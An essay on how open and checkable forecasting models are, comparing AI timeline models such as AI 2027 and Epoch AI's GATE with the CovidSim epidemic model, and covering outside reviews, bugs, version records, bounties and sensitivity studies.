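Someone who could pick the version afterwards would score 0.20 or 0.09, depending on the outcome. No single forecast could have guaranteed both scores, because the first requires a probability of at least 55% and the second requires a probability of at most 30%. This can happen without anyone cheating, because if a website shows only its latest version, supporters will remember whichever figure did well and critics will remember the one that did badly.

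A forecaster can still correct mistakes. The fair way is to keep both the original and the corrected forecast and score each from its own date, allowing for what the forecaster had learned by the later date. This requires saving the full distribution for each forecast, since a median alone doesn't give the probability that the event will happen by the end of 2027.

The definition has to stay fixed too. In *AI 2027*, a company has a superhuman coder if it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The later Automated Coder has a different definition. The 2025 forecast also assumes no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves. The forecaster should state in writing beforehand whether the forecast still counts if a company pauses for a few months, because people would otherwise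 disagree about it.

### How the main projects compare

| Item | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | *AI 2027* timelines model | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | On the website | In the paper and documentation | Mostly described in words | On the website, many in drop-down sections |
| Reasons for parameters | In the playground and report | For nearly every default | For each forecaster | Explanations linked from the website |
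| Whose values | Davidson's | The Epoch AI team's | Each forecaster's | Each author's preset |
| Code | Public | None mentioned at launch | Public | None mentioned at launch |
| Versions | No numbered releases | No number in the documentation | Separate folders | Dated updates |
| History of changes | Two sets of medians, unexplained | None in the documentation | Effect of each change | Blog posts |

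Each project does something the others should copy. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* directs readers to different documents depending on whether they want the conclusions, the reasons behind the design or the mathematics, much as the health guidance recommends. GATE has the most complete reasons for its parameters, and the *AI 2027* page has the most informative account of a revision. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project also added a dated note to its December 2025 launch post, directing readers to a clarification. This helps because many people arrive at a forecast through an old link.

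GATE has the weakest record of versions. Its launch post calls it a "first version", and the documentation mentions future versions, but its two copies have no dates or version numbers. Epoch AI asks users to report bugs by email. With a public list of reported bugs, a user who gets a strange result could check whether someone else has already reported it.

### The reviews of GATE

Unlike most forecasters, Epoch AI published two outside reviews of its model, GATE, including the unfavourable parts. One was by the economist Ben Golub, who called the model an impressive achievement and thought it could appear in a leading economics journal. He particularly liked its distinction between better chips, which improve only newly installed hardware, and better algorithms, which improve all the hardware in use.

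His only real disagreement was with the idea that an economy can accumulate "digital workers". A company starts and stops copies of an AI system as it needs them, so he thought that what accumulates is algorithms and specialised hardware. His other criticisms concern what the model leaves out or doesn't explain:

- GATE keeps *ρ*, the substitution between tasks, constant. Golub expects the relationship between human and AI work to change as AI goes from routine work to managing people, and thinks this could alter many of the predictions.
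- GATE's planner faces no taxes or subsidies, and Golub thought that adding them would be the easiest extension. He also warned that companies might invest too much in AI research rather than too little, because they don't bear the cost of the risks they create.
- The trade-off between training an AI system and running it for longer needs a clearer justification, since the largest systems usually cost the most to run.
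- The main text of the paper should explain how the program solves the model.

Golub also complained that he had not come away with one central idea he could explain to a colleague, and he suggested putting a very small version of the model near the start. This is good advice for any large forecasting model, and Kwa's eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Model does something similar. His suggestion to smooth the jagged curves on the website seems less wise, even with a note disclosing the smoothing, because a jagged curve may be the only visible sign that GATE's optimiser has failed.

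The second reviewer, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, spent about three hours on the paper and was more critical. He thought GATE made "fatal assumptions" about takeoff that effectively ignored the possibility of AI being faster or better than people. Even the website's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median, and he couldn't work out which parameters caused the difference. He asked for presets closer to his views, though he suspected no settings could represent them. He also started a simulation that never finished.

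Greenblatt linked to his annotated copy of the paper, so readers can check what he was criticising. Golub quoted some sentences but didn't identify the draft. Neither review has a date or a reply from Epoch AI. The current documentation states that a gradient-based optimiser solves the model, but readers can't tell whether Epoch AI added this because Golub asked for an explanation.

*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* is an earlier and better example from AI safety. In it, Joe Carlsmith collected outside reviews of his own report, put his replies in blue beside the reviewers' comments, and listed each reviewer's probabilities and main objections in a table. He added more reviews in 2022 and 2023, noting the date each time. He also recorded that one economist declined to make a review public.

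## Does publishing a model make it more trustworthy?

People who defend publishing a model usually point to the checking that follows. Written out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. Disclosure lets outsiders check the model.
2. Some competent outsiders will check it.
3. The authors will correct what the outsiders find.
4. Readers who saw the original result will hear about the correction.

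The argument fails if any of these is false. If each holds 80% of the time when the earlier ones hold, only 41% of errors lead to a correction that readers hear about.

### How the premises fared with *AI 2027*

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* is good evidence that publishing a model helps critics find its errors, since they needed the code to notice the bug in the research speed-up. But publishing the code only helps if it produces the results people quote, and the most widely shared graph didn't come from the published code.

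Whether anyone competent checks a published model depends heavily on how much attention it gets. titotal at first planned to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, and only opened the code after a video about it had drawn millions of views. The critique took up titotal's spare time and ended up almost as long as the write-up it examined. When the AI Futures Project released its next model, a forum reader asked titotal for a similar review. titotal wasn't excited about returning to the subject but would probably take a look at some point. The newer model has more parameters and needed checking at least as much.

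The authors corrected their mistakes, but slowly. In June 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the critique wouldn't move their overall median significantly and that the research speed-up seemed reasonable. Lifland later edited the reply to say that a significant shift was plausible. The authors disclosed the bug in December.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, and nobody seems to have counted how many of them later saw the corrected median. Even if a tenth of them heard about the correction, which seems generous, about 900,000 did not. Newspapers still muddled the group's forecasts long after it published clarifications.

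### Why release a model known to be rough?

The authors expected to find errors, so they offered bounties. They wanted to show readers why they considered 2027 plausible, and had limited time to do it. Kokotajlo gives an example of how explicit numbers help. He strongly disagreed with a published analysis by Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, and found in its details an estimate that running transformative AI would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computation than running GPT-4. The two could then argue about that number instead of trading general impressions.

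Lifland and Kokotajlo also wanted to give other people something to build on. Few researchers publish quantitative timelines, and the two worried that fear of leaving something out would stop even those few. They challenged their critics to do better and ran a contest for rival scenarios. titotal responded with one called "Slopworld", but doesn't regard it as a forecast.

Their most general reason is that modelling combined with intuition beats intuition alone. Kokotajlo moved his own median to 2028 in significant part because of the model, which suggests it did more than justify a date he had already chosen. The change doesn't show that the combination is more accurate, and too few forecasts have resolved to tell.

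Lifland adds that people can't avoid relying on some timeline. Law school has a high cost now and benefits spread over a career, so deciding whether to go without thinking about AI means assuming it is far away. This is right, but how good the forecast needs to be depends on the decision. After corrections to the *AI 2027* model, its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from 55% to about 30%. A student who would skip law school at any probability above 10% would skip it with either figure, but a student whose threshold is 40% would skip it at 55% and attend at 30%.

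### Rigour that the inputs don't earn

titotal's main complaint about the presentation is that *AI 2027* came with five research appendices and a codebase, which made it look like the product of rigorous modelling. titotal suspects that this, together with a compelling story, is why it spread. A program runs just as smoothly on guesses as on measurements, and most readers never see which it contains. One commenter on the critique argued that a forecaster who picks the curve, and then picks the parameters that feel right, might as well draw the graph by hand.

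Lifland conceded much of this. He said he had tried not to tune the parameters to fit his beliefs but probably did so to some extent, and he agreed that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. He had also hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer because he feared some readers would dismiss the forecast as useless, though he acknowledged that this might be motivated reasoning. Those readers were the ones who most needed the disclaimer, and he eventually added one.

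Another commenter defended the model as a sanity check, meant to show that the authors' worldview didn't obviously contradict existing trends. This is a fairer description of what the model can do, but a check is only informative if the forecast could have failed it. Since titotal had fitted several incompatible futures to the same data, a forecaster could make almost any date pass.

Anyone who opens a playground with a conclusion in mind has the same freedom. Suppose a model forecasts a wait of 10 years and has ten parameters, each of which can shorten or lengthen the wait by 10% without looking unreasonable. Moving all ten one way gives 3.5 years, and moving them all the other way gives 26. A critic who has the settings can undo these changes one at a time. This is the usual defence of such models, since a column written with the same agenda has no settings to undo. But a critic who sees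 only a screenshot of the graph can't do this, because the screenshot doesn't include the settings.

### Do critics punish the wrong people?

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi argues that if critics examined most statements about AI as rigorously as the AI 2027 forecasts, they would very quickly reach "I made it up". Forecasters who publish their code get a public list of their errors, which those who offer only a confident date avoid. At worst, this discourages forecasters from publishing. Readers can counter this by asking what an unexplained forecast is based on and trusting it less if they get no answer.

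titotal advises people to make plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, and not to base life decisions on models like this one. A reply on the EA Forum, from somebody who works on AI governance, accepts nearly all of titotal's technical points and rejects the advice. Staying in one's current job is also a bet, it argues, and it rests on an unstated model in which the future looks much like the past. The reply also doubts that robust plans exist in governance. Someone who expects artificial general intelligence within a few years might go straight into state-level policy, while someone who expects it in thirty would do better to build up expertise first, and a compromise between the two could be poor in both cases. The writer does grant that false alarms may be especially costly in governance, because they damage credibility.

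This is a good defence of using flawed forecasts, but a weaker one of how this forecast was presented, because readers can act just as well on a forecast labelled "mostly guesswork" as on one that looks as rigorous as physics.

### CovidSim, from secret code to public checks

The best test of these arguments comes from epidemiology, where a model influenced governments before outsiders could inspect it. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March 2020, presented simulations of the coronavirus epidemic by a team at Imperial College London. Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course* (2020) gives the best-known figures, 510,000 deaths in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States without extreme action, and reports that both governments quickly changed course. The report predicted about 250,000 British deaths even with milder measures, according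 to a press round-up by the health policy organisation KFF. The report's summary states that the modelling "has informed policymaking in the UK and other countries in recent weeks", so the model was influencing policy before the public had seen even its results.

The program, later called CovidSim, simulates millions of people who meet at home, school and work and infect each other with some probability. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, describes it in Communications of the ACM as about 15,000 lines of code that Neil Ferguson's laboratory had adapted from earlier models. The Spectator Australia reports that Ferguson had not released the code because it was largely undocumented and would make little sense to outsiders. In April the team put a version on GitHub that Microsoft and others had helped to clean up, rather than the code that had produced the report.

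Critics' complaints about the Imperial team's code included missing comments and buried assumptions. The most serious charge came from a pseudonymous software engineer, Sue Denim. Daily Friend's *Why the secrecy* (2020) relates that she found the program could give different results from the same inputs and random seed. Some variation of this kind is harmless. When several processor cores share the work, they may finish in a different order each time and so use the random numbers differently. But the program also had a bug. *Corona virus* (2020), a forum thread that reproduces a newspaper article, quotes researchers in Edinburgh who got "quite different" results from two runs with identical settings, except that the second reused a network file saved by the first. According to the programmer Holsti (2020), the Imperial team first blamed the use of multiple cores, then found and fixed the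 error after users reported that it also happened on a single core.

The criticism showed that the released program had a bug and that its developers had tested it poorly, but not whether the bug had affected the report, or by how much. Newspapers still quoted experts who called the code "totally unreliable", and opponents of lockdown used the criticism to support their case. The article with that quote also mentions the fix, but well below the headline, which suggests that corrections to a criticism have as much trouble reaching readers as corrections to a forecast.

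At the end of May, Stephen Eglen of Cambridge independently ran the new code and issued a certificate (CODECHECK, 2020) as part of a project that reruns the code behind scientific papers. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* reports that his output files were identical to those Ferguson had generated with the same code. The results differed from those in the March report, mostly by less than 5%. The new version used slightly different population data and averaged ten runs, while the report had used one.

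Chance would produce a difference of about that size. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) found that total deaths varied by around 5% between runs with different seeds. If that 5% is the standard deviation, a single run would typically differ from the average of ten runs by 5.2%. Eglen's check was therefore strong evidence that the new program did the same job as the old one. The University of Cambridge points out that he did not review the epidemiology.

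Rice and colleagues in Edinburgh used the public code to reproduce the report's main results, then compared the model with the deaths recorded since March. It matched them well only with a higher *reproduction number*, the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. The report's milder scenarios used 2.2 and 2.4, but the best fit was probably between 3 and 3.5. After four rounds of infection, a value of 3.5 produces about 4.5 times as many new cases as 2.4.

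They also found that the settings file for one scenario left out the university closures that the report described. Nobody could have discovered this from the report alone. University of Edinburgh's *Simulation model reveals new information on the spread of Covid-19* nevertheless announced that the results "verify that the predictions made from the original model were accurate". The paper supports only the narrower claim that the model could have forecast well with a number nobody knew in early March.

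In February 2021, a team from the Dutch research institute CWI, University College London and other institutions published the most informative check, a sensitivity study. They first got access to the original, unreleased program and reproduced the report's results exactly on a cloud service, but not on an ordinary Linux machine. They then varied 60 of the public version's 940 parameters in exploratory tests, kept the 19 that mattered most, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

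| Result | Stricter scenario, reproduction number 2.4 | Looser scenario, reproduction number 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average spread of the inputs | 20% | 20% |
| Average spread of predicted deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Amplification | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |
| Share of the variation from three parameters | about 50% | about 67% |

Spread here is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The three parameters were the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before patients isolate. The March report had predicted 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario. The new runs averaged almost double that, and a few gave five or six times as many.

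Critics had spent weeks on whether the program gave exactly the same answer twice. Random variation between seeds was around 5%, while uncertainty about the parameters was roughly eight to twelve times as large. The sensitivity study didn't find the right parameter values. Its input ranges came from data and expert opinion, and neither scenario's range of predictions matched the recorded deaths well, partly because the study held the reproduction number fixed.

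Openness therefore worked in this case, but late, as Britain had been in lockdown for two months by the time of Eglen's certificate. According to Wooldridge, Ferguson held that better software engineering would have delayed the report, and he later estimated that locking down a week earlier might have saved 20,000 lives. That is a strong reason to publish a result before the code is tidy, but a poor reason to keep the code private for another six weeks. Wooldridge thinks the apparent reluctance to share it fed conspiracy theories.

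### What openness cannot reach

A model can also be certified as reproducible and still face serious scientific objections. In *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*, Eglen (2020) reproduced the main findings of a different Imperial model, which estimated how well lockdowns and other measures had worked in Europe. That study had passed peer review at *Nature*. Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed* reports that Swedish researchers then argued in the same journal that the model had fundamental shortcomings and couldn't support its published conclusions, a dispute that rerunning the code could not have settled.

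Parameters set by judgment are even harder to check. Epidemiologists got a better estimate of the reproduction number within months from counts of new cases. Nobody can measure the time horizon an AI needs to automate coding until an AI has done it. Readers of a public model can see that Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree about that time horizon, but they can't tell from the model who is right.

AI companies also hold much of the best evidence, such as how much AI speeds up their own research, and any internal forecasts. If a public model uses a company's figure as an input, readers can't check how the company produced it. Not all models used in government briefings are open either, as Peter Coveney, who worked on the sensitivity study, stresses in CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*. He adds that the study was only possible because Ferguson's team had opened their code.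 Confidential access is a partial substitute for openness. The CWI team ran a program the public never saw and reported the result. An AI company could let outside forecasters do the same with its data, but readers would still have to trust the people who got access.

Few people are also willing to check published models. In *Accuracy of COVID modeling code*, a May 2020 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2020) wrote that he had not had much luck finding reviewers for the earlier epidemic models, even though governments were acting on such models during the pandemic. Forecasters who put a notebook online and hear nothing should not conclude that it is correct.

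### Bounties, reviews and rivals

The economist Tyler Cowen read titotal's critique as proof that people who warn about AI should submit their models to traditional peer review. Zvi replied that the critique *was* peer review, and that it had worked. He has a point about speed, because a forecast could be out of date by the time a journal published it. Rice and colleagues wrote their paper in June 2020 and the *BMJ* published it in October, while the AI Futures Project revises its forecasts about every four months. But Zvi advises anyone who wants peer review to "earn it with views", whereas a journal finds referees even for papers that nobody is talking about.

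Modellers who can't count on views have other ways to obtain scrutiny.

| Method | Most likely to find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Clear mistakes in the code or text | Pays nothing for confirming that a part is right |
| Commissioned review | Whatever the reviewer is asked to look for | The review may be brief, and the modeller often chooses the reviewer |
| Rival model | Doubtful assumptions about structure | Takes months, and often borrows the original's inputs |

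Bounties are cheap because the modeller pays only for results. The AI Futures Project paid two bounties for criticism that moved a median by more than two years, but it is doubtful that the money motivated the work. If titotal spent 50 hours on the critique, the $500 payment works out at $10 an hour. A bounty probably does more to signal that criticism is welcome than to pay for the work, so it will attract few people to a model they don't already care about.

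A commissioned reviewer examines a model whether or not it is famous. What the review covers depends on the question asked and the time allowed. Eglen reran the code but did not assess the science, while Greenblatt's short review of GATE dealt mainly with its assumptions. Outside funding makes such reviews more independent. Mozilla supported Codecheck, according to the Software Sustainability Institute's *Institute Fellow Stephen Eglen’s Codecheck initiative confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*. A British research grant paid for the Edinburgh study (BMJ press release, 2020), and European Union funding supported the sensitivity study, according to CWI's *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations*. AI forecasting has no comparable funder for checks, and having one would probably improve the field more than another playground would.

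Rival models take the most work, but they can test assumptions that the other two methods mostly leave unchanged. Debugging can't show whether time horizons should grow superexponentially. A forecaster who doubts it can build a model without that assumption, as Kwa did when he dropped time horizon altogether, and the same evidence can later test both forecasts. The comparison isn't very useful unless the modelers choose their inputs separately and agree beforehand on which event they are forecasting.

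A small team's best first purchase is probably a few days of a programmer's time before launch. The programmer would compare the write-up with the code line by line, run the model backwards, and try some absurd inputs. These tests would probably have caught the main faults in the *AI 2027* program before a million people had seen the forecast.
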